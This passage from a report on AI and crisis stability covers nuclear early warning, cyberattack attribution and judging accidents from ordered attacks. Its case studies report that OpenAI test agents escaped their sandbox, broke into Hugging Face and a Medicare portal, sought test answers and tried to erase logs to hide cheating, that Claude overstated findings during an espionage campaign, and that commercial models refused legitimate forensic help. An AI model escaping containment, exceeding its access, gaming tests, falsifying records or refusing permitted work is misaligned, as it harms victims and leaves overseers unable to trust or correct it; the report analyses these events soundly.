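A broader reply is that armed forces have strong reasons not to use AI recklessly. Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, writes that "militaries want their systems to work". Militaries test equipment strictly, and leaders dislike arrangements that limit their options in a crisis. He asks why a military that knows AI's flaws would fully automate its early warning. People also make mistakes when tired, angry or badly trained, so some software might make nuclear forces safer.

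Uncrewed nuclear weapons are a test of this argument. In 2016 Robin Rand, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers, said the new B-21 would have a crew and that he liked having a "man in the loop", especially for nuclear missions. Russia, by contrast, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could reportedly operate by itself for long periods, although analysts disagree about how far along it is. Horowitz calls the Russian case "admittedly a large caveat". He also notes that a drone able to stay at sea for months might make a small nuclear force more secure, because it would spend less time in port, where it would be easy to hit.

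The desire for control is a good argument against formal delegation but a much weaker one against cognitive offloading, because leaders can reserve every launch decision for humans and still rely on software to assess what is happening. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that an AI mistake could cause a disaster even if a human makes the final decision, since automation bias can affect that person. The experiments with cadets and Israeli personnel suggest that such bias isn't inevitable, but none tested people who had used a reliable warning system for years.

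The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many experts who warn about AI in nuclear command also expect it to help in some ways, such as by improving early warning and tracking enemy systems more consistently.

### Trust over a technology's life

Horowitz explains the disagreement by suggesting that both sides may be right at different times. He compares how well a technology works with how well people think it works, and divides its life into three stages. In the first, the automation bias period, people expect more than the technology can deliver and stop looking for errors. In the second, the "trust gap", accidents and disappointment have lowered their expectations while the technology has kept improving. In the third, calibration, people have enough experience for their expectations to match its performance.

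Horowitz thinks the danger to strategic stability is greatest during the automation bias period. A military might rely on warning software that isn't ready, or take risks in a crisis because it overestimates its surveillance. During the trust gap, officers might ignore software that would have exposed a false alarm. He compares this to the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles to repeating rifles that already worked well. He adds that a little too much distrust may be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

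This theory predicts that the danger is greatest when AI improves at a moderate pace, because the software may impress people enough for them to deploy it while it still has serious flaws. If AI improves very quickly, warning systems may become reliable before they cause much harm. If it improves slowly, militaries may decide it isn't ready and leave it out of those systems.

The theory seems too optimistic about what happens once the software is good. If consistently accurate tools lead to more automation-bias errors, as Lyell and Coiera found, over-reliance might be worst near the end of the technology's life. It is also difficult for crews to learn how much to trust the software, because they can see how it handles ordinary nights and test launches but not how it handles a real attack by an enemy who is jamming the sensors. And if developers keep replacing the software, crews may have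 to start learning again with each version.

Horowitz calls his model notional and accepts that some technologies, such as DVD players, were never hyped. He expects training to help people calibrate their trust in AI sooner, partly because his work with Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to over-rely on it.

Horowitz's second main claim is that the more confident a government is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less it needs AI that might gain a few minutes but could also fail. He thinks this may explain why American officials sound unenthusiastic about using AI in core nuclear tasks. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to take that risk. He attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed weapons to its sense that its conventional forces are weaker than America's, which makes it more dependent on nuclear weapons.

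If he is right, AI surveillance and risky automation could reinforce each other. One country's tracking software would make its rival less confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and the rival might then automate more of its warning and launch systems. The first country would then have more reason to fear a mistaken launch.

Existing alert policies don't fully support the claim, however. The United States and Russia have by far the largest arsenals but keep weapons ready to launch within minutes, while China and India, with smaller ones, have usually kept warheads and launchers apart. The comparison is imperfect because alert levels don't measure AI use, and arsenal size is only a rough guide to how secure a government feels. Still, it suggests that habit, doctrine and weapon type can matter as much as how secure a government feels.

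Horowitz thinks the type of government matters too. Autocrats often distrust their own officers, who might refuse an order to launch. An algorithm would reduce the number of people between the leader and the weapons. Autocrats also dislike giving away power, which might at first make them wary of AI, but he expects their distrust of people to eventually outweigh that wariness.

People also disagree about how the world has avoided accidental nuclear war. According to normal accident theory, serious accidents are bound to happen in complex systems with closely linked parts, however careful people are. Those who accept this and think the world survived the Cold War mostly by luck will see AI as another source of complexity, while those who credit planning and training will think militaries can manage AI in the same way.

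Horowitz finds no empirical evidence that could settle the dispute. Militaries are only beginning to use AI in nuclear systems, and he writes that it is hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about its effect on strategic stability. Waiting for more evidence may not help much. If the risk of nuclear war were 0.5% a year and AI doubled it to 1%, the chance of getting through 20 years without a nuclear war would fall from 90% to 82%, so two decades without one would barely help to show whether AI had doubled the risk. Records of false alarms and how crews responded to them would accumulate much faster, but governments seldom publish them.

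## Does AI make it harder to tell who carried out an attack?

A government under cyberattack needs some idea of who is responsible before it can sensibly decide whether to retaliate. When an AI agent (software that carries out a series of tasks by itself) does the hacking, it leaves fewer traces of the human habits that investigators look for, but it may also leave detailed records with the company that runs the model. AI can therefore make it harder for the victim to trace the attack's origin but easier for an AI company, which may be in another country and may take weeks to notice the attack.

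### How investigators identify an attacker

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as reducing uncertainty on three levels. Technical staff work out how the attacker got in, analysts build a profile of the operation, and officials judge who is responsible and why. Certainty usually falls from one level to the next, because a computer's records can show how a program entered a network but rarely why anyone sent it.

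Small personal slips can help investigators identify an attacker. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike linked a hacker who called himself "cpyy" to a real person through website registrations. The man's online photo albums showed military hats and a building in Shanghai, which the researcher identified as the headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

Intelligence agencies can also use sources that companies don't have. In 1998 American investigators discovered that foreign spies had been stealing files from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. They started with the digital evidence, then added intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images that might show new communications equipment on suspected buildings. The combined evidence let them attribute the theft to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan therefore think states with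 strong intelligence agencies are better at attribution than even very capable companies.

Politics also affects attribution. Governments spend more on investigating attacks that do more damage, and officials tend to find the culprit they expect. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that local Shia activists had attacked the national oil company. The investigators might conclude that Iran had ordered the attack, even if the evidence didn't fully support this.

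### What an agent hides and what it records

Rid and Buchanan provide the examples in the middle column of this table. The right-hand column is inference.

| Trace | Example | When an AI agent does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | Chinese officers' servers kept Shanghai office hours and went quiet at lunch | The agent can work all night, though the people supervising it still sleep |
| Language | Mistakes in a deceptive email | A language model writes fluently in many languages |
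| Code | The Stuxnet and Duqu programs shared rare components, which suggested the same authors | Standard tools that anyone can download may be enough |
| Servers | Attackers reuse the same machines to save money | The agent can switch machines quickly but still needs some |
| Targets | One program searched for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue" | Little changes if a person chose the target |

Losing a trace makes it harder to clear a suspect as well as to blame one. As an invented example, suppose investigators are 70% sure that a rival carried out an attack. Activity that matches the rival's office hours is 80% likely if the rival did it and 20% likely if somebody else did. A match would raise their suspicion to 90%, and a mismatch would cut it to 37%. If an AI agent works around the clock, its hours aren't evidence either way, so their suspicion stays at 70%. Investigators who have lost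 enough traces can rely only on what they believed before the attack.

An AI company's records can make up for some of this. They may include a customer's payment details, the time of each session and every instruction the customer gave, which together come close to a written copy of the plan. But customers can use false names, and a company can search only its own records. An attacker can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, which leaves no record with an AI company.

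### GTG-1002

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and named the group behind the campaign GTG-1002.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Anthropic based this estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

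The 80% to 90% figure measures effort and gives little indication of who was in charge. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and decided which data to take. Attribution means finding the organisation that made those choices. In that respect GTG-1002 was still a human operation with a small staff, though that left fewer people who could make the kind of mistake that exposed "cpyy".

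Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, with "high confidence" according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), but its report doesn't explain why. Some of the evidence in the report suggests a large organisation, such as signs that the hackers passed their access to other teams after the first break-in. But many governments have teams of hackers and an interest in spying on a chemical company. The hackers overwhelmingly used standard tools, and Rid and Buchanan note that widely used code does little to identify an attacker.

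Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised the report for leaving out indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own networks. Without them, outsiders couldn't check the claim about China or even confirm that much of the campaign had happened. CrowdStrike, by contrast, had published its case against "cpyy" step by step.

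Anthropic may have had good reasons for not publishing its evidence. Doing so could teach the group what to hide next time, and customer records are private. Its conclusion may well be right, but a government that wanted to punish China for the campaign would have to either take an American company's word for it or find its own evidence.

A label like GTG-1002 also lets a company track a group across cases without knowing who its members are. A catalogue entry for a misuse report Anthropic published in September 2026 lists 37 such labels. Recognising a repeat attacker is much easier than proving which government employs it, and people who hear about a numbered group may not notice whether the company has proved who employs the group or only recognised it.

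### Hugging Face finds an intruder

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent system had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes much of what the intruder did, but the company didn't know who the intruder was or which model had powered the agents. It suggested the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one with no restrictions.

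Both guesses were wrong. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. The agents had escaped their isolated test environment and looked for the answers to the test.

OpenAI had received warnings. On 27 June an alert led its staff to unusual activity in one of these tests, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, after reading about the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

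Another alert on 19 July prompted a wider search. OpenAI says that the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had stolen them, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI discovered it was the culprit while trying to warn the victim.

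Each company had half the evidence. The server name alone would have been a weak clue, because someone who had hacked OpenAI could have left the same trace. The matching credentials made the case much stronger, but the companies found the match only because they were willing to compare records. Rival militaries would be reluctant to do that, especially if it revealed which of their systems an intruder had reached.

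The account of the incident comes mostly from OpenAI. It hired CrowdStrike to help validate key findings and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked those two to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the June warning and the days when OpenAI worked out what had happened. The attribution still looks solid, because a company has little reason to confess falsely to hacking another company and Hugging Face's evidence was consistent with OpenAI's account.

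The incident also shows a weakness in using an AI company's logs as evidence. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to hide that they had cheated on a test. The models' written reasoning, which OpenAI could read, described these attempts openly. A future model's reasoning might describe such attempts less openly, or the model's owner might not keep the reasoning.

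### The Australian portal

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and copied files that were not public. The Australian government didn't notice the intrusion. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the intrusion to 18 June. A timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government gave to parliament, puts it in the early morning of 19 June, Canberra time. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 84 days after Albanese's date, or 83 if both dates are in Canberra time.

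| Delay (Canberra dates) | Days |
|---|---|
| From the intrusion on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it by 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office hearing about it | 9 |

The first delay was partly due to the scale of the search, since OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of training and test runs. The second is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew which agent was responsible and which government owned the portal but took four weeks to send an email. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The news took another week to reach the prime minister's office, even though the culprit had identified itself.

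Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese criticised the late warning but also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Australia might still not know about the breach if OpenAI had never reviewed its old runs.

People then disagreed about whether the agent had hacked anything. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the site's archived code appeared to direct visitors to the data without asking for a password. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs. In its email, which became public later, OpenAI said the model had read internal program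 files and created a test file on the server, which makes an innocent explanation less likely.

Outsiders could reconstruct some of what the agents did. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours searching public data for traces of the agents. They found, for example, that an agent had posted a request for Australian prescription data on a public wiki on 21 June. They also found signs that agents had probed other sites, including those of the American financial regulator and the International Energy Agency. But some records were gone or inaccessible, so the team couldn't rule out that agents had accessed sensitive data.

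Majid and colleagues also knew from the start that they were looking for OpenAI's agents. Confirming a suspect is much easier than picking one out from all the governments, criminals and AI companies that might have been responsible.

AI companies can also use their logs to rule themselves out. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face intrusion and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This is useful if people trust the company to search its own records honestly. At the same hearing, OpenAI's strategy chief said that live monitoring had since allowed OpenAI to warn New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. If so, much of the delay in the Medicare case was avoidable.

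### If the agent had entered a military network

Neither agent is known to have entered a military network, so we can only infer what would have happened in a crisis. Suppose two navies are facing each other across a strait, and one finds an intruder in the network that tracks its fuel and ammunition. The intruder works day and night with standard tools. Analysts would probably suspect the other navy, and little in the technical evidence would change their minds.

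Analysts might not consider that an attack could be a runaway test by a private company. Hugging Face, which knows AI well, publicly suggested two explanations, but not the true one. After the events of 2026, an analyst would be more likely to think of a runaway test, but an officer who has to brief an admiral in an hour may still leave it out.

Investigators could also identify the attacker too late to inform a government's response. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents nine days after they first broke in. President Kennedy took six days to announce his response to the missiles in Cuba. On the Medicare timetable, the company would not even have recorded the intrusion until almost eight weeks into the crisis.

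There are reasons to expect a better result. Armed forces watch their networks more closely than a health agency watches a statistics portal, and their intelligence agencies might know that the rival had ordered no such operation. Governments have also tolerated a lot of digital spying without using force. The navy in this example would be more likely to disconnect the network, raise its alert level or hack the rival in return than to open fire. Any of these could still make the crisis worse, particularly if the rival had done nothing and took the response as an unprovoked attack.

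A correct technical trace could mislead the victim too. If an American company's AI agent had entered a Chinese military network, the trail would lead to an American company's server. Chinese officials would identify the right country but might wrongly blame its government. Whether they believed an explanation from Washington would depend on how they judged its intentions.

### When analysts ask AI who did it

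Investigators also use AI to work out what happened in an attack. Hugging Face used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. In a crisis, that time could be very valuable. Rid and Buchanan complained in 2014 that there were more incidents than investigators. Faster software would let governments look into intrusions they now ignore.

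Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial AI models, but they refused to help because their safeguards didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. A defence ministry that relied on a commercial model could run into the same refusal during a crisis. It would also need to be careful about using a company's model to investigate an attack in which that company was a suspect.

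All this work was on the technical level, where software helps most. It established what the intruder had done, but two companies identified the intruder by comparing their records. An analyst who asks a chatbot "who did this?" hands over the part of the job with the least evidence. The experiments with trick questions suggest that people who ask before thinking about a problem themselves may accept the answer too easily. A tool that listed several suspects, with the evidence for and against each, would better fit Rid and Buchanan's recommendation to consider competing hypotheses.

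Attackers can also plant evidence for the software to find. In February 2018, hackers disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Their program contained a hidden identifying detail that perfectly matched earlier North Korean malware. The security company Kaspersky looked more closely and found that the detail didn't fit the rest of the code because someone had forged it. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A tool that ranked suspects by code similarity would have put North Korea first, possibly with very high confidence.

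AI could make such false flags easier. A language model can imitate a foreign hacker's spelling mistakes, and an AI agent can easily work during another country's office hours. An attacker with a copy of the same attribution software could keep adjusting the planted evidence until the software attributed the attack to the intended country. Intercepted phone calls and human sources are harder to fake, but a tool that analyzes only digital evidence would leave them out.

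Software can also make up evidence without enemy interference. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic's investigators then used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign's data. The hackers found out quickly when a password failed, but an analyst may get no such correction when software invents a link to a foreign ministry.

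Hugging Face reported how much time its software saved but not how often it was wrong. It could estimate the error rate by having people check a random sample of the 17,000 events. If they checked 200 and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 1.5%. That could still mean about 250 misread events, possibly including the one that pointed to the attacker.

Testing whether software can name the right attacker is harder. The test would need solved cases, including some with planted evidence, and a record of the confidence level the software gave for each answer. The cases would also have to be absent from the model's training data, because a model that names the culprit in a famous attack may only be repeating what investigators published, and those findings would not yet exist in a crisis.

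## Can the other side tell an accident from an order?

A government that knows who attacked it still has to work out whether anyone meant to attack. It may have to guess, because the evidence is often just a radar track, some wreckage and a statement from the other side calling it an accident.

### Four explanations for one missile

If a missile from one country's warship sank a rival's patrol boat and killed ten sailors, at least four explanations would fit, and each would call for a different response.

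| Explanation | What happened on the warship | What the rival should want |
|---|---|---|
| An order | The government decided to sink the boat | To make another attack too costly, by retaliating or threatening to |
| A human mistake | The crew took the boat for an attacker | An apology, compensation and better training |
| Bad AI advice | Software labelled the boat hostile and an officer approved the shot | The same, plus the withdrawal of the software from every ship that uses it |
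| A malfunction | The missile launched although nobody had approved it | The immediate disabling of similar launchers |

The survivors would describe the same missile in all four cases. An intercepted recording of an officer telling the crew to fire would rule out a malfunction, but officers also give that command when they have misjudged a target or accepted bad advice.

A rival may start a war if it mistakes a malfunction for an ordered attack, but dismissing an ordered attack as a malfunction may invite another. Bad AI advice can also be repeated, because 40 other ships may be running the same software. If another crew follows the same advice a week later, the rival will see two identical attacks and reasonably suspect a campaign.

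Machines sometimes act without anyone's approval. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat. The Coast Guard had to rescue the tug's captain. If the tug had belonged to a rival navy, that navy would have had little reason to assume that a test had gone wrong.

The four explanations can also overlap. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship because of the chatbot's false report, Beijing would have been right to conclude that American commanders ordered the boarding and mistaken only about their reason. It might well have dismissed the true reason as a cover story.

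### An excuse that costs nothing

A government that ordered an attack and wants to avoid retaliation has a reason to blame the machine, and so does a government whose machine really failed. Since both would offer the same excuse, the victim learns very little from hearing it.

Claiming that an attack was an accident does little to convince the victim when a government that ordered the attack would probably claim the same. In a hypothetical case, the victim initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack was unintended. If a government would claim an accident 95% of the time after an unintended attack and 90% of the time after one it ordered, the claim raises the victim's estimate to only 31%.

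The victim would learn much more if the attacking government opened its records to foreign investigators. If a government would do this 60% of the time after an accident but only 5% of the time after ordering an attack, the victim's estimate of the chance of an accident should rise to 84% if the records are opened and fall to 15% if they aren't. But honest militaries also have good reasons for secrecy, since targeting records could show a rival how to fool the software. If a government would open its records only 20% of the time after an accident, a refusal would lower the estimate only to about 27%.

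A conciliatory gesture makes a claim of accident believable only if it is harder for a government that ordered the attack than for one that made a mistake. Compensation mostly fails this test because both would pay the same amount. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid $28 million for the damage and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA also dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. China accepted the money but still rejected the explanation that the bombing was a mistake.

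Grounding the weapon is a better signal of an accident. A military whose missile fired by itself already wants to stop using it, whereas one that ordered the attack would be giving up a weapon it still wants. But grounding is hard to verify, because a rival can watch ships return to port but can't see whether a headquarters has switched off its targeting software. During a crisis, even an honest government may refuse to ground a system it depends on for defence.

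A government that sells a weapon abroad or wants to keep using it may be better off blaming a person than the machine. After the Minab school strike, for example, unnamed sources blamed people, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They may well be right, but officials who wanted to protect the software would have given the same answer.

### India's missile in Pakistan

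In March 2022 Pakistan had to judge an excuse of this kind from another nuclear power, though no AI was involved. On the evening of 9 March, India accidentally launched a missile that crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometres inside the border. It was very probably a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* reconstructs what Pakistan saw. At 18:43:43 local time, its air force picked up a fast object 104 kilometres inside India. It flew south-west, turned north-west and crossed the border three minutes later. It crashed at 18:50:29, less than seven minutes after detection.

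Pakistan also seems to have been partly wrong about the missile's flight. Its officers first detected the missile near Sirsa, but Indian officials said it was launched near Ambala, almost 175 kilometres away. The Federation finds India's version more likely because there is a known BrahMos base near Ambala. Pakistan put the missile's speed at Mach 2.5 to 3, but its own figures (124 kilometres inside Pakistan in under four minutes) imply less than Mach 2. The missile may have been slowing down. A government trying to infer intent from the flight path would have been working from uncertain data.

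Pakistani officials also couldn't see the warhead on radar. They described the missile as "certainly unarmed" the next day, after it had crashed. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) cites an unnamed Pakistani official who called the missile nuclear-capable, although the Federation found no public evidence that a BrahMos can carry a nuclear weapon.

India's explanation came slowly and then changed.

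| Date | What India did or said |
|---|---|
| 9 March 2022 | Did not use its military hotlines to warn Pakistan, according to Pakistani officials |
| 11 March, after Pakistan had announced the incident | Blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance |
| The following weeks | Officials blamed human error |
| 23 August 2022 | The air force said three officers had departed from procedure, and dismissed them |
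| March 2024 | The air force told the Delhi High Court that the missile's combat connectors had stayed attached to a junction box |

The Federation points out that India had a financial reason to prefer human error as the explanation. In January it had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, its largest defence export contract, and a fault that let the missile launch itself would have made it hard to sell.

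Both explanations may be partly true. In the court filing, reported in Samaa TV's *IAF admits this failure behind accidental BrahMos missile firing into Pakistan*, the air force faulted a convoy commander for not making sure the missiles were disconnected before the convoy moved. But Indian defence sources had earlier said that a launch required bypassing the safety locks and entering launch codes, and leaving a connector attached doesn't obviously do either. One of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, has sued the air force, saying it unfairly blamed him.

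Pakistan wanted a joint investigation, and its Press Information Department published a list of questions for India, including whether India's armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile. India investigated alone. When it announced the dismissals, the Pakistani government rejected what it called a "veneer of individual human error", Newsweek Pakistan reported.

In a study for a Pakistani think tank, Kazmi goes further, ruling out an accidental launch. She thinks India most likely targeted Pakistan deliberately. This seems improbable, because although a single unarmed missile might have tested Pakistan's air defences, India would have risked a great deal to do so. An Indian government lawyer later told the High Court that the launch could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. Still,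 India never let outsiders examine the evidence that might refute Kazmi's theory.

### Why Pakistan held back

Pakistan held back for two days before it heard India's explanation, so that explanation can't account for Pakistan's initial restraint. At its press conference on 10 March, the Pakistani military said it was not attributing any intention to India and left India to explain, according to the Stimson Center's *Political incentives will determine the next India-Pakistan missile agreement*.

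The physical evidence probably mattered more. A single missile without a warhead had damaged some civilian property and killed no one, and a real attack would have looked different. Kimball adds that relations were fairly calm at the time. Pakistani officials said they had not tried to shoot the missile down because their peacetime procedures differed from those for a crisis.

Pakistan suspended all flights for nearly six hours and put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert, according to Indian media reports that the Federation cites. The bases reportedly stayed on alert until 14 March, three days after India blamed a malfunction. India's statement apparently didn't end the alert at once, though alerts may simply take time to wind down.

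The Federation of American Scientists calls the outcome very lucky. Had the missile killed people, or arrived during the 2019 crisis in which the two countries bombed each other's territory, India's two days of silence could have been disastrous. In the one similar case, a Soviet missile flew far off course in 1986 and landed in China, also without starting a war, but two lucky outcomes are little reason to expect the same next time.

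An AI error could easily produce more misleading evidence than the BrahMos did. A missile that fires by accident may come down almost anywhere, as this one did. But when software misidentifies a target and an officer approves the strike, an armed missile flies where the officer sent it. If an Indian system had mistaken a Pakistani radar station for a launcher about to fire, Pakistan would have found a precise hit on a valuable military site, which would have looked like the result of an order. Chinese officials had a similar reason to doubt that the 1999 bombing of their embassy was an accident, since the bombs landed where American planners had aimed them.

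### Do people believe claims of accident?

No published survey experiment or wargame appears to have tested whether the public or officials believe a foreign government when it blames an attack on an accident or an AI error. Research on related questions gives some hints.

Leal and Musgrave studied public reactions to cyberattacks and found that support for harsh retaliation rose with the harm done. People treated billions of dollars in economic damage much like several deaths. The reason given for the attack mattered less than the attack itself, according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022). Excuses might therefore do little good once people have died, although the finding may not apply to accidents, because giving a reason for an attack is different from claiming that nobody meant to attack.

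Intent seems to matter when people know what it was. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* summarises a study in which Roblin described civilian deaths as accidental, foreseeable or intentional. Support for using force was highest when the deaths were accidental and lowest when they were intentional. The respondents were told the intent, whereas a government in a crisis has to decide whether to believe what it is told.

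Hedgecock and Sukin, in *Responding to Uncertainty*, come closer to studying that kind of doubt. Their survey experiment varied the type of attack, its effects, and the certainty and timing of attribution. They argue that covertness, meaning how certain the attribution is and when it comes, affects escalation more than whether the attack is digital or physical, or how much damage it does. However, their respondents were unsure who had attacked, not whether the attacker had meant to.

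In Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises, language models usually read their opponents' accidents as deliberate, but that says little about people.

A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could describe the same deadly strike to all participants and vary whether the attacker blames a person, an AI recommendation or a malfunction, or gives no explanation. Half of each group would also learn that the attacker had grounded the system. Researchers would need roughly 400 people in each of the eight resulting groups, or about 3,200 in all, to detect a 10-point difference in belief between any two. They could easily recruit that many members of the public, but probably couldn't recruit that many senior officials.

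### Can a state reconstruct its own decision?

A government can't credibly blame AI if it doesn't know whether it used any. On 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack in Jordan killed three Americans. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian. In the month of the strikes, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that the military had been using computer vision to find possible threats.

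Two years later, Airwars and The Independent asked the military whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication" that anyone used AI in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

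Airwars sees a contradiction between these answers. Both could be true if the investigators had no record of which software the planners used, but then "no indication" would mean almost nothing. It seems quite possible that they had no such record, because Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. An AI error is at least plausible in this case, since Airwars also reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in deserts like western Iraq's.

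Records may have improved since then. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Project Maven, said his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for the intelligence products AI generates. But the disclosure will help people investigating a strike only if the planners copied it into the strike's file.

Joe Chapa, a research fellow at the University of Massachusetts Boston, testified in September 2026 about the problem of auditing AI recommendations and reconstructing them afterwards. He was speaking at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a US congressional hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission and covered by Oliverio. To reconstruct a recommendation, an investigator would need the data the system had at the time, its exact software version, the list it displayed and a record of what the officer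 did with that list. Running the software again is a poor substitute because language models often answer the same question differently, as Jensen and colleagues found. A model that recommended a strike on Tuesday might recommend waiting when investigators run it again on Friday.

Even complete records might not show whether an officer who approved a strike after eight seconds was careless or had already studied the site for a week. They could at least show that somebody approved the strike, which would help rule out a malfunction.

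In *Losing the Loop*, a National Defense University essay that gives their own views, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that greater autonomy makes it harder to say who decided. As systems do more by themselves, human authority moves to earlier choices about design, programming and authorisation, and spreads among designers, commanders and operators. In the patrol boat example, an engineer might have set how sensitive the software was to fast boats, an admiral might have approved its use in crowded waters, and a lieutenant might have accepted its label. All of them may have acted reasonably. If the rival then asks who meant to sink the boat, the honest answer could be that nobody did, which would sound like an evasion.

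Annett and Giordano offer no measurements to support this argument, and authority was already spread out before AI. India's inquiry into a missile with no AI in it had to sort out what several people in a convoy had done. AI adds people who may work for a private company and may have made the important choice years earlier, with no particular boat in mind.

### Responsibility without intent

Under international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. This rule is set out in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which lawyers generally treat as reflecting binding custom. A targeting system is equipment the armed forces use, so a government can't escape responsibility by blaming the software.

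India was therefore responsible for its missile whether or not three officers broke procedure. The rule covers only people acting in an official capacity, so a soldier who stole a launcher for private reasons might fall outside it. This gave Pakistan's question about "rogue elements" some legal weight.

A state can be responsible for an act without having broken the law. Lawyers disagree about whether a state violates the ban on using force when it fires in self-defence because of an honest and reasonable mistake. A state can also plead force majeure, arguing that an unforeseen event beyond its control made it impossible to comply. But that defence fails if the state accepted the risk, and a navy that deployed software it knew could misidentify boats would struggle to call a misidentification unforeseen.

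The rule on responsibility covers an order, a human mistake, bad AI advice and a malfunction alike. This helps a court decide who should pay, but a government also has to judge intent to know whether another missile is coming. In 1996, eight years after the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. It expressed deep regret without admitting legal liability, and Iranian officials have continued to call the attack deliberate.

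## Which measures would give people time to judge and make decisions traceable?

To keep a mistake from starting a war, people have to catch it before anyone fires or show quickly afterwards that it was a mistake. Compensation that comes years later, as it did for Iran Air Flight 655, is too late to help. The measures most likely to help are routine ones, such as marking which claims in an intelligence report came from AI and having a second person check the original sources. Governments have mostly promised instead to keep a human in charge of the final decision, but that would not have added a safeguard in the case of the Chinese ship, where human officers were already preparing to board.

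### Training people to doubt a good tool

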